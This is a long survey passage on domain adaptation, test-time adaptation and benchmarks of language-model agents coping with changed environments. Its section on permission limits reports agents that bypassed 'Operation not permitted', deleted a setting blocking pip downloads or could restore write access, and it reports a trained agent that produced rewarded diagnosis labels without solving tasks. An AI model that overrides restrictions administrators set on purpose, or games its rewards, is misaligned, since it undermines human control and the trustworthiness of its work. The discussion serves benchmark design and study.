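In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) asked when a classifier trained on source data will work on target data. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' email that has to serve a new user. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs and a rule for labelling them, so their "domain" includes part of what Balloch calls the task.

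For a classifier h from a set of candidates H, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(D_S, D_T) + λ

The left side is the error rate on the target. The terms on the right are:

- ε_S(h), the error rate on the source;
- d(D_S, D_T), the distance between the two distributions of inputs;
- λ, the combined error of the best joint predictor, which is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H can reach.

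The distance depends on H. Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates on source inputs and on target inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of classifiers in H, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs, and the full theorem adds a term for the estimation error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

For the repainted room, λ is 0 because the rule "yellow opens, blue doesn't" is right before and after. The distance may still be 2 if some candidates respond to wall colour. The limit on the target error is then 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which guarantees nothing. If the classifier uses features that leave out the walls, the distance and the limit both fall to 0, so matching the inputs solves the problem.

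After the key swap, the distance is 0 because the pictures haven't changed. But any classifier's right answers before the swap become wrong afterwards, and its wrong answers become right, so its two error rates add up to 1. This makes λ 1. The old rule has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1, which equals the limit that the theorem gives. No method that matches inputs can improve on this, because the inputs already match. If only one door in ten had a new lock, and the pictures showed which door it was, λ would be 0.1 and the old rule would fail on 10% of the pictures.

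Only labelled data from the target, such as the results of trying the keys, can correct the rule. Ben-David and colleagues therefore also studied classifiers that minimise a weighted error:

α ε_T(h) + (1 − α) ε_S(h)

For the key swap, the weighted error is α for the old rule and 1 − α for the new one, so the agent adopts the new rule only if α is above 0.5. Suppose it has 1,000 results from before the swap and 5 from after it. If each result counts equally, α is 5/1,005, or about 0.005, and the agent keeps the old rule until it has more than 1,000 new results. Ben-David and colleagues show how to choose a better α from the distance and the amounts of data. But an agent that judged its old data by the distance alone would still trust them completely after the swap.

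The theorem covers classifiers with two possible answers and assumes independent samples, so it applies to judging whether a key will work but not to a whole policy, whose actions determine what the agent sees next.

### Matching the inputs

Domain-adversarial training, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced, tries to reduce the distance term directly. It needs labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and it trains three networks together:

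1. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers.
2. A label predictor uses those numbers to predict the label, and learns from the source data.
3. A domain classifier uses the same numbers to guess whether the input came from the source or the target.

The domain classifier learns to guess well, while the feature extractor learns to make it guess badly. A gradient reversal layer between the two produces this contest. As *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) explains, the layer passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. An update to the feature extractor's weights θ is therefore

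θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − c ∂L_d/∂θ)

where L_y is the label predictor's error, L_d is the domain classifier's error, μ is the learning rate and c sets the strength of the matching. If training succeeds, the features still predict the label but no longer reveal which domain the input came from.

In the repainted room, the domain classifier would at first rely on the walls, and the feature extractor would learn to leave them out. After the key swap, the domain classifier could do no better than chance from the start, so the reversed gradient would carry no useful information and the agent would keep fetching the yellow key.

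Matching features can also make a classifier less accurate. Suppose that in one building, 90% of doors take the yellow key and 10% take the blue, and the colour of each door's frame shows which. In another building the frames mean the same, but the shares are reversed. A classifier trained only on the first building would be right at every door in the second. But if its features were perfectly matched across the two buildings, it would predict "yellow" at 90% of doors in both. It could then be right at no more than 20% of doors in the second building: the 10% that take the yellow key and the 10% for which it predicts blue. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) presents a case with the same 20% ceiling, in which training on the source alone would have worked.

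*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower bound on the error in such cases, and the bound rises with the difference between the label shares. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the inputs that belong to each label change between domains. In the building example, matching the features removes the distance between them but raises λ, because the same features stand for yellow-key doors in one building and blue-key doors in the other.

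In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) tested domain-adversarial training on sentiment analysis. They trained small classifiers on product and restaurant reviews, using features from language models with fixed weights, and tested them on film reviews and financial news. On film reviews, which resemble the training data, none of the methods tested, including this one, made a noticeable difference. On financial news, domain-adversarial training raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, from 0.309 to 0.389 for a small general model. It lowered the score from 0.902 to 0.796 for FinBERT, which had already been trained on financial text.

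Tran and colleagues suggest that the matching eroded what FinBERT already knew about finance. Differences in label shares between the two datasets may also have contributed. About 49% of the training reviews were positive, compared with 61% of the financial sentences, so perfect matching would force errors on at least 12% of those sentences. The evidence for either explanation is thin, because the financial test had only 93 sentences and the FinBERT scores come from single runs. When the researchers repeated runs with their largest model, the standard deviation reached 0.118, which is larger than FinBERT's drop.

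### Adapting while the test is running

A deployed model may no longer have its training data, and the target data may arrive only as the model has to respond to them. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed a method for this setting, which uses only the trained model and unlabelled test inputs. It makes the model's predictions more confident. The measure of confidence is entropy:

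H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. A 60/40 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because confident predictions are more often correct.

For each batch of test inputs, Tent does the following:

1. It rescales the signals in the network's normalisation layers, using the mean and spread of the current batch instead of those from training.
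2. It makes its predictions.
3. It adjusts one scale and one shift per channel in those layers to reduce the average entropy, which affects the next batch. These parameters make up less than 1% of the model.

On the most heavily corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the original model had an error rate of 40.8%. Domain-adversarial training reduced it to 18.3% using source data, and Tent reduced it to 14.3% without source data. Rescaling alone reduced it to 17.3%, so Tent's entropy step accounted for only about a tenth of its improvement.

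*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports a similar split across all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in that benchmark. Tent improved accuracy by 13.29 percentage points on average, and rescaling alone improved it by 12.17. Tent did worse than no adaptation in 6 of the 75 conditions, and the largest reported loss was 1.14 points. All six were mild corruptions, such as slight changes in brightness, where the original model was already at least 90% accurate. Tent's accuracy also did not collapse over 256 consecutive batches without a reset, though this was tested with one model on one benchmark.

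Tent can fail badly when the model starts out mostly wrong. Wang and colleagues report that a model trained on handwritten digits had an error rate of 71.3% on photographs of house numbers, and Tent raised it to 79.8%. A method that trained on source and target data together had an error rate of 38.7%.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to a bias that exists before Tent starts. When the inputs shift, examples of different classes can end up close together on the same side of the model's decision boundary. Entropy minimisation, which makes predictions more confident, then pushes the mixed group further into the wrong class. On photographs with heavy artificial fog, a model labelled 25.5% of the images "geyser" before entropy minimisation and 99.3% afterwards. The true share was 0.2%. *ZeroSiam* (2025) also describes this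 shift towards one dominant class, along with a shortcut in which the model reduces entropy by enlarging its output scores.

Averages can hide this kind of failure. Nielen and colleagues tested Tent on tissue images from five hospitals, training on one hospital and adapting to another. Tent raised the average accuracy of one type of network from 87.4% to 87.9%, but accuracy fell to chance level for a substantial share of hospital pairs. In one pair, the model labelled 85% of images normal before adaptation and 100% afterwards, although about half showed tumours. Their remedy, which gives less weight to images from classes the model predicts too often, raised the average to 96.5%. It assumes the classes occur about equally often. In a test where long runs of images came from a single class, its default version scored 42.2% on one network, compared with 53.0% for Tent. Averaging the class frequencies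 over more batches raised its score to 56.2%.

Methods that use only inputs and confidence cannot adapt to the key swap. An agent that chooses the yellow key with probability 0.98 already has very low entropy, and Tent would push that probability closer to 1 because it doesn't take into account that the door failed to open. Balloch's "online test-time adaptation" has a similar name, but his agents also learn from rewards and the results of their actions, which is how they can discover that a rule has changed.

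### Measuring whether earlier training helped

To find out whether earlier training helps an agent, a tester can compare it with a newcomer that starts learning in the target environment from nothing. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a survey from 2009, Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone describe several ways to make this comparison:

- jumpstart: the difference in performance at the very start, before either agent has learned anything in the target;
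- time to threshold: how long each agent takes to reach a chosen level;
- asymptotic performance: the level each agent finally reaches;
- total reward: everything each agent earns over the test.

Suppose an agent trained to use the yellow key moves to one of two new buildings. The yellow key works in one building, and the blue key works in the other. An untrained agent learns either building equally fast. The table shows invented success rates.

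| Episodes | Newcomer | Trained agent, yellow key works | Trained agent, blue key works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 101–200 | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| 201–300 | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 301–400 | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| 401–500 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 501–600 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Total successes | 330 | 470 | 220 |

Where the yellow key works, earlier training gives a jumpstart of about 40 percentage points. The agent reaches 80% one block of episodes sooner than the newcomer and opens 140 more doors. Where the blue key works, the agent reaches 80% one block later than the newcomer and opens 110 fewer doors. This is negative transfer, in which an agent does worse with earlier training than without it. Jumpstart and asymptotic performance would not reveal it here, because both agents start at 0% and finish at 90%.

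The measures can also conflict. In Balloch's grid where deadly lava became harmless, a trained agent that kept to its old route would earn 0.972 per episode, while an agent starting from scratch that found the shortcut would earn 0.991. The trained agent would have a large jumpstart but slightly lower asymptotic performance. It could stay ahead in total reward for a long time, because the new agent would need about 51 episodes on the shortcut to make up for each early episode in which it earned nothing.

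Real negative transfer is harder to establish than these examples suggest. The slow recovery of Balloch's PPO agents in the deadly-lava maze may be a case of it, but the results varied widely between runs. We can't tell from his transfer area under the curve, because it doesn't compare the agent with one that had no earlier training.

A tester must also decide whether to count the time spent on earlier training. If the agent in the table had needed 400 episodes to learn about yellow keys, and this saved 100 episodes later, it would still have used 300 more episodes in total. The total matters to a designer deciding whether to train in a cheaper environment first. After a sudden change, the earlier training has already happened, so only the time in the changed environment counts.

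### From simulation to a real robot

Robotics is the most common practical reason to train in another environment first. A simulator can run thousands of attempts quickly, and a fall in simulation breaks nothing. But no simulator matches reality exactly. The inputs may differ because the simulated pictures look too clean, or the same command may have a different result on the real robot because the simulated floor has too much grip. Making the pictures more realistic can reduce the first mismatch but not the second.

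Engineers can measure the real robot and correct the simulator, let the robot practise in the real world, or vary the simulation so widely that reality falls within its range. The last approach is called domain randomisation. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues used it to train an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and the detector could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Rapid Motor Adaptation similarly varies friction, loads and motor strength in simulation.

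All these approaches rely on something the agent at the door doesn't have. The engineers know that the robot will leave the simulator, and roughly when, so it doesn't need to detect the change. They also know a good deal about the target. The same swap of keys becomes a different test depending on what is available beforehand:

| Available before scoring starts | How to prepare for the blue key | What the score then measures |
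|---|---|---|
| The new rule | Train with a blue-key lock in simulation | Ordinary learning |
| A list of possible rules | Train with both kinds of lock | Recognising which rule holds |
| Unscored practice in the changed grid | Fine-tune there | The level reached, but not the speed |
| Nothing | No specific preparation | Both the speed of recovery and the level reached |

Unscored practice in a changed environment can hide large differences between agents. In Balloch's experiment, among the runs that recovered from the key swap, those using NoisyNets recovered sooner on average than those using plain PPO. If both methods had been given 3 million unscored steps in the changed grid, every run that recovered within the experiment would have done so before scoring began, and a tester would have seen no sign that one method was faster.

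### Whether adaptation is a kind of transfer

In the NovGrid paper, Balloch and colleagues call adaptation to novelty a "superset" of domain adaptation. Balloch's thesis instead classifies it as a type of transfer learning, specifically online test-time adaptation where a transformation links source and target.

The "superset" claim is about what can change. Balloch and colleagues describe domain adaptation as dealing with different distributions over the same features, whereas a novelty can also alter how the environment works. The key swap therefore falls outside their definition of domain adaptation. It fits the definition used by Ben-David and colleagues, who include the labelling rule in the domain and allow it to differ between source and target, but λ is so large in this case that source data can't help.

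The claim also fails if it covers test conditions. Tran and colleagues trained their classifiers on the same sentences they later tested them on, though without the labels. This is standard in domain adaptation but would invalidate a test of adaptation to sudden change. Adaptation to novelty therefore covers more kinds of change than domain adaptation in the narrow sense, but under stricter conditions. Balloch later placed adaptation to novelty within transfer learning, which is easier to defend because transfer learning allows any kind of change and any amount of preparation.

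According to Balloch, novelty differs from other online test-time adaptation problems because it involves a transformation "that can be characterized and specified". He regards this as a guarantee that the source and target are more closely connected than two arbitrary problems. Taken literally, the condition doesn't guarantee this, because for any two MDPs that someone can write down, there is a transformation that replaces the first one's transitions and rewards with the second one's. In NovGrid, for example, a user adds a novelty by writing a new function for building the grid, which the software uses from the chosen episode onward. The software doesn't require the new grid to resemble the old one.

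The condition might exclude more cases if somebody had to be able to describe the change, but they would be the wrong cases. If a robot's gripper weakens and no engineer can say why, the robot has to adapt just as it would if the cause were known. The NovGrid paper requires a "realistic" transformation, which sounds stricter, but it doesn't define the word, and even a move from a warehouse to a forest is realistic.

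Limiting the size of the transformation would make the condition more restrictive, but size is hard to define. It could mean the number of transitions that change. The key swap would then be tiny, since it affects only attempts to open the door with a key. Size could also mean λ, the measure of how badly the old and new rules conflict. The swap would then be the largest possible change for judging which key works, while new paint could change every picture the agent sees and leave λ at 0. Counting transitions is more useful for finding out how much of the agent's knowledge survives, and λ is more useful for finding out whether the agent can safely keep following its old rule.

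Balloch also requires that the agent has never trained on the target. This does exclude real cases, such as a robot that practised in simulation with both kinds of lock.

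## Finding where language-model agents fail to adapt

Testers can rarely be sure whether a change is new to an agent built on a large language model, because the model's training text describes so many locks, keys and computers. In their work on terminal agents, Singh and colleagues start instead from what an agent assumed in a successful run.

### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Their pipeline, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), alters a task's software environment but not its instruction or its grader, the fixed script that checks the result. It relies on one language model, GPT-5.5, for every step that needs judgement:

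1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. At least one attempt must pass.
2. It reads these attempts and lists assumptions that the instruction doesn't guarantee. They concern what the agent will see, which tools it can use, what it is allowed to do and how commands behave.
3. It proposes a change that makes one assumption false, builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution.
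4. The pipeline runs both reference solutions there. The new one must pass and the original one must fail.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must pass, every passing attempt must show a response to the change, and no attempt may cheat.

One task is to count the log-file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". In the changed version, the logs use a text encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters. An ordinary search then reports zero matches, with no error message. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, looked at the raw bytes and decoded the files before counting. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated its searches and concluded that the words weren't there.

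Because the original solution must fail, the tests exclude changes that only open a shortcut. They also include only lasting changes, not temporary failures such as a jammed lock. An agent that never retried a failed command would therefore score no worse on these tests, but it would do badly on a computer with an unreliable network.

### How much success the changes cost

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of tasks, with five attempts per task. In all three sets, every model did worse on the changed tasks than on the original ones. On ET-eval, the models passed an average of 84.1% of the original tasks but only 53.4% of the changed ones. The corresponding averages were 63.6% and 37.6% for TB-Lite, and 56.2% and 39.8% for Terminal-Bench 2.

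The researchers chose the test pairs to cover a range of difficulty, judged partly by how much each change hurt two models' performance in trial runs. Gentler changes would have produced smaller falls, so these falls don't estimate how often ordinary software updates cause agents to fail.

Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate fell from 94.5% on the original tasks to 61.9% after the changes, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 89.4% to 74.2%.

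The ranking of models also depends on whether a tester reports the absolute or relative drop in success. The adaptation gap is the absolute drop, which is the success rate on the original tasks minus the rate on the changed tasks. Dividing the gap by the original rate gives the relative drop, the share of its original success that the model lost. The table shows both measures for Terminal-Bench 2.

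| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap, in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 79.7% | 9.1 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 | 18% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 73.8% | 61.4% | 12.4 | 17% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 21.1% | 6.9% | 14.3 | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.0% | 13.3% | 14.7 | 53% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.0% | 16.6% | 23.4 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.9% | 46.6% | 29.3 | 39% |

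GPT-OSS-120B adapts about twice as well as GPT-5.4-mini when measured by the gap, but worse when measured by the share of success lost, which was more than half for GPT-OSS-120B and 39% for GPT-5.4-mini. Mistral-Large-3's gap is close to Kimi-2.6's only because Mistral-Large-3 rarely succeeded before the change.

The share lost is the better of the two for comparing models of very different ability, but a weak model's few successes come mostly from easy tasks, and the changes to those tasks may be easier or harder than average. Comparing two models only on tasks that both solve reliably in the original version would avoid this problem. Someone who just wants to choose an agent can look at the success rate on the changed tasks, where GPT-5.4-mini is far ahead of GPT-OSS-120B.

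### What disclosure recovers

Singh and colleagues also ran a third version of each ET-eval task. The environment was the changed one, but the instruction stated exactly what had changed, without advising the agent what to do about it. They calculated the share of the gap that this recovered:

(disclosed − changed) / (original − changed)

Telling the models what had changed recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the gap therefore came from the models not knowing about the changes. Some changes remained difficult even for models that knew about them, perhaps because the new solution was longer or less familiar.

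Disclosure draws an agent's attention to a change and also explains the cause before the agent has committed to a plan. With the log files, for example, an agent that knows about the encoding doesn't have to work out why its search returned zero. Disclosure could therefore help even an agent that would have noticed the change on its own. To find out whether the agents had failed to notice the changes, to explain them, or to revise their plans, the researchers had to read the runs without disclosure.

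### From recognising a change to acting on it

GPT-5.5 labelled each step of the ET-eval runs by how far the agent had got in dealing with the change. An agent *recognises* the change when it treats the evidence as unexpected. It *diagnoses* the change when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a response, and it *revises* its strategy when a new method gets past the obstacle.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
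|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised changes equally often. Most of Grok-4.20's shortfall arises at diagnosis, where it lost about 25 points, compared with 8 between diagnosis and revision. The last row counts only successful revisions, so it would leave out an agent that correctly diagnosed the problem and changed its method but still failed.

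Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8%. Diagnosis seems to help, though agents sometimes succeed without it. When Grok-4.20 revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. These are correlations, and some changes may be easier both to diagnose and to overcome.

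The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran in a non-reasoning mode. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. But effort can't fully explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without extra reasoning and had the smallest gap of all seven models on ET-eval.

### Training on changed environments

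Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to see whether practice narrows the gap. Most of their runs used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. One run used ECHO, which also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. All the results below are for ET-eval, whose tasks were not in the training data.

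| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap, in points | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, half the tasks ordinary and the other half changed | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |

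Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap between success on the original and changed tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but the model lost 80% of its success under changes both before and after training. The training made it better at the tasks but no better at coping with changes. Replacing half of the training data with changed environments raised success on the changed tasks from 11.1% to 29.5% and slightly improved success on the original ones.

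ECHO reached 26.3% on the changed tasks without practising on any, nearly as high as GRPO with changed environments. Learning to predict the terminal's output may help an agent notice when the output is wrong, which is how WorldCloner detects a broken rule, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Training the agent to label each command with its purpose (execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify) further raised success on the changed tasks, to 37.9%. Rewarding particular behaviour was less successful. One scheme rewarded the agent for trying new fixes after a failure and a diagnosis. The agent then labelled a command as diagnosis or revision soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but its success fell to 25.1% and the share of commands that failed rose from 17% to 41%. It had learned to produce the rewarded steps, which did little to solve the task.

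The same pipeline built the training and test environments, so the agent may partly have learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, performance rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%, and AGNI also made the changes to those tasks' environments. A test on changes from real software updates would be more convincing.

### Relying on GPT-5.5 throughout

GPT-5.5 found the assumptions, built the changed tasks, solved them and judged the runs, and it was also one of the seven models compared. Each role could distort the results in a different way.

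GPT-5.5 was the solver, so the task set excluded any task it could never solve, even if another model could have solved it. This favours GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was also the source of the assumptions that the changes targeted, which puts it at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues checked whether the changes also affected the other models. Agents used the altered component in 90.7% to 99.0% of runs on changed tasks, and successful runs rarely avoided it. The changes are therefore relevant to every model, though an agent can use a component without relying on the assumption that the change broke.

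These biases didn't guarantee GPT-5.5 first place. On ET-eval, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as well on the changed tasks and had smaller gaps. The main success rates also don't depend on GPT-5.5's judgments, because fixed scripts determine whether a run passes.

The stage labels depend on the judge, GPT-5.5, which had to support each label with the agent's visible reasoning, its commands or their output. A model that writes little about its reasoning could therefore be credited with fewer diagnoses than it made, which might affect Grok-4.20 in particular. GPT-5.5 may also be better at interpreting reasoning written in its own style. Having people label a sample of runs without knowing which model produced them would show how much of the 23-point difference in diagnosis remains.

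### Rules that change during the episode

In AGNI's tasks, the change is already in place when the agent types its first command. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a hidden rule while the agent is working.

The agent sees a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and chooses one of four actions ranging from mildest to strongest. For example, it might decide how firmly to respond to signs of a cyberattack. A hidden rule determines which numbers matter and in which direction. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent test cases, called probes, and see how well every action would have scored on them. At some point, one relevant number stops mattering, another takes its place, and the effect of a third reverses. Nobody tells the agent whether or when this will happen.

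The main score, calibrated accuracy, is 0% for random choices and 100% for the best possible ones, with partial credit for choices that are nearly as good. Of eight models, Gemini-3.8-Flash did best, at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 61.9%. Three further settings each altered one condition:

| Setting | What is different | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | The rule never changes | +6.2 points |
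| Evidence given | The agent can still see the cases it has already decided | +9.4 points |
| Forced probing | The agent must probe before every batch | −2.0 points |

The 6.2-point figure understates the immediate loss because it is averaged over whole episodes, including the part before the rule changed. The six models that were clearly better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

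The evidence in "evidence given" is the agent's own history, not outside help. By default, the benchmark deletes past cases and the agent's choices from its memory, leaving only the scores and the probes. Many real agents keep a log of what they have done, so part of the difficulty comes from the test's design. A full record can also hurt after a change. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with one and probed much less. Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on old cases that no longer applied.

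Forced probing raised the average number of distinct probes from 33.9 to 53.8 but didn't improve the score. Wang and colleagues infer that the agents choose uninformative probes, though they didn't measure this directly. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally, arguing that current agents explore by varying how they sample from a fixed distribution, when they should use what they observe to improve a predictive model.

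Reversals were harder to recognise than replacements. In 17.7% of episodes, the agent identified which number had replaced which but missed the reversal, while in 4.1% it identified the reversal but missed the replacement. The key swap resembles a reversal because colour still matters but its effect has flipped, so an agent that checks only whether colour still matters would miss the swap.

### Expectations from training and expectations from the same run

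Suppose one agent has read that yellow keys open doors, and it comes to a door that has only ever taken a blue key. Another agent has been opening a door with a yellow key all morning when somebody changes the lock. Both try the yellow key and fail, but only the second agent's environment has changed.

The first agent has nothing to compare the failure with. The environment never changes during its own observations, so a changepoint detector would find nothing, and detection delay has no clear meaning. The agent only has to accept that a general expectation doesn't hold here. This is the situation in AGNI.

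The second agent has a record of the old lock. This helps it detect the change, because it can repeat an earlier probe and compare the results, but the record also supports a conclusion that is now wrong. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, agents tended to describe the change more accurately in episodes where they repeated more of their earlier probes. After detecting the change, the agent must stop relying on evidence that was correct when collected. In 36.3% of the episodes where the two descriptions could be compared, agents described the rule the same way before and after it changed.

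The remedies differ as well. Clearing memory would remove the second agent's outdated experience but not the first agent's expectation, which is in its trained weights. Training on many changed environments could weaken that expectation, as it seems to have done for Qwen3-8B. Singh and colleagues didn't test whether such training also helps an agent that meets a change midway.

A terminal task could test both situations with the same obstacle. In one version, the output folder would be read-only from the start. In the other, it would become read-only after the agent had saved a file there.

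### Changes that produce no error message

Two other benchmarks vary how clearly the environment signals a problem. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave agents travel-planning tasks that they could complete with various combinations of priced tools, and asked them to find the cheapest combination. Partway through some runs, the agents were told that some tools had become unavailable or that the user's preferences had changed. In other runs, prices changed or some combined tools disappeared without notice.

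Unannounced price changes hurt performance more than announced tool withdrawals did, even though the withdrawals altered the best plan more. On the shorter tasks, GPT-5 found the exact cheapest plan about 95% of the time when nothing changed. Price changes lowered this by around 20 points, and tool withdrawals by only 5 to 10. In the hardest version with price changes, GPT-5 succeeded 34.9% of the time. These models date from 2025, so the differences between types of change are more informative now than the scores.

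*CostBench* attributes the difference to the lack of notice, since the agent must detect a price change before it can replan. But silently removing tools had no consistent effect, perhaps because it left fewer plans to consider. The result could also be due to the old plan still working after a price change but costing too much, which makes price changes similar to shortcuts.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, tested agents on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools. They replaced some of the tools an agent needed with substitutes that returned an error message, returned nonsense such as a refund status of "tuna", or performed a similar but different function. At least one route to the answer always remained. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% with no replacements to 11.4% in the most severe condition, and agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without an error message.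 The most severe condition also left only the longest route, so part of that fall reflects a harder task rather than a failure to adapt.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) gave agents something very close to a shortcut by placing a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. On Terminal-Bench, agents saw the solution file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks involving simulated apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". GPT-OSS-120B saw this text in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

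Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the runs in which GPT-OSS-120B and another model, GLM-4.7, ignored the solution. Usually the agent never mentioned the solution, and the language model found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Making the agent's choices more random had almost no effect, but a message asking it to reflect when it first saw the file raised the share of runs that used it from 37% to 53%.

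The researchers also tried three kinds of fine-tuning, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared partway through a task, but none made agents more likely to use the solution. Training did succeed with AGNI's environments, where an agent fails until it changes its approach. An agent that ignores a planted solution can still complete the task in the usual way, so it has less to learn from.

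### When an obstacle is a permission limit

In all these tests, an obstacle is something to overcome, but some obstacles are meant to stop the agent. If the yellow key no longer works, the lock may be faulty, or the owner may have changed it to keep the agent out. The failed attempt looks the same in both cases. A grader that checks only whether the agent reached the goal gives full marks for finding another way in, even if the owner meant to keep it out.

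Some of AGNI's changes are ambiguous in this way. In one task, a command for starting background programs fails to launch a server and returns the message "Operation not permitted". The successful agent started the server without that command. In another, a setting prevents Python's package installer, pip, from searching for packages online, and the successful agent deleted the setting. Singh and colleagues suggest that an agent facing a read-only folder could restore its own write access. Each response would be sensible if the restriction were accidental, but on a company's computers, an administrator might have set it up on purpose.

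The instruction can help an agent decide whether it may remove an obstacle. In the pip task, the user asked the agent to repair the installer so that it could install packages, which reasonably covers changing the installer's settings. A request to save a report doesn't obviously include permission to change who may write to a folder. The form of the obstacle is also a clue, since a stray character that stops a script from running is probably a mistake, whereas an explicit setting that blocks downloads probably isn't. It also matters whether the new approach leaves the restriction in place, as it does when the agent saves the report in a folder it may already use and tells the user where it is. If there is no permitted alternative, the agent can stop and ask.

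AGNI's grader would count stopping as a failure, and it might also reject a report in the wrong folder. The pipeline discards tasks in which GPT-5.5 cheated, but it defines cheating by the task's requirements, not by the wishes of whoever runs the computer. Rewarding only success during training could also teach an agent to get around restrictions as well as faults, because one of AGNI's four groups of assumptions concerns what the agent is permitted to do. Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether this happens, but they acknowledge that agents may complete tasks by violating operational constraints, and they propose future tests of whether agents respect access boundaries.

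One such test could present the same read-only folder in two versions. In the first, a note in the folder says that a failed update left it read-only and that anyone may restore access, so the agent should restore it. In the second, the note says that auditors need the files to stay as they are. The agent should then save its work elsewhere or report that it can't continue, and the grader should accept either. Scoring the versions separately would identify agents that override every restriction as well as those that give up at every obstacle.

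## Testing the abilities separately in one environment

Someone testing language models has to guess what each agent expected before the test. In the two-key grid, the tester controls everything the agent has experienced, so copies of one trained agent can face different surprises under otherwise equal conditions. The procedure below uses five surprises, each presented to a saved copy of an agent that has learned to open the door with the yellow key.

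### The five conditions

| Condition | Correct behaviour | Primary measure | What a high score doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single jam: the yellow key fails once, then works again | Try the yellow key again and keep using it | Needless updates: episodes spent on the blue key or wandering, beyond the number in runs without a jam | That the agent can learn anything |
| Permanent switch: from an unannounced moment, only the blue key works | Rule out a jam, then fetch the blue key every time | Success rate over a fixed number of episodes after the switch | That the agent would tolerate a jam, or still knows how to use the yellow key |
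| Reversal: the blue key works for 200 episodes, then the yellow key works again | Return to the yellow key sooner than an agent that has never used it | Successes after the reversal, minus those of an agent that first learned with the blue key | That the agent could serve both kinds of door in one building |
| Repainted room: new wall colours, same rules | Carry on as before | Successes lost in the first episodes after the painting | That the agent can correct a rule |
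| New building, with practice time | Reuse what it knows about keys and doors, and learn the layout during practice | Successes after practice, minus those of a newcomer with the same practice | That the agent could cope without notice or practice |

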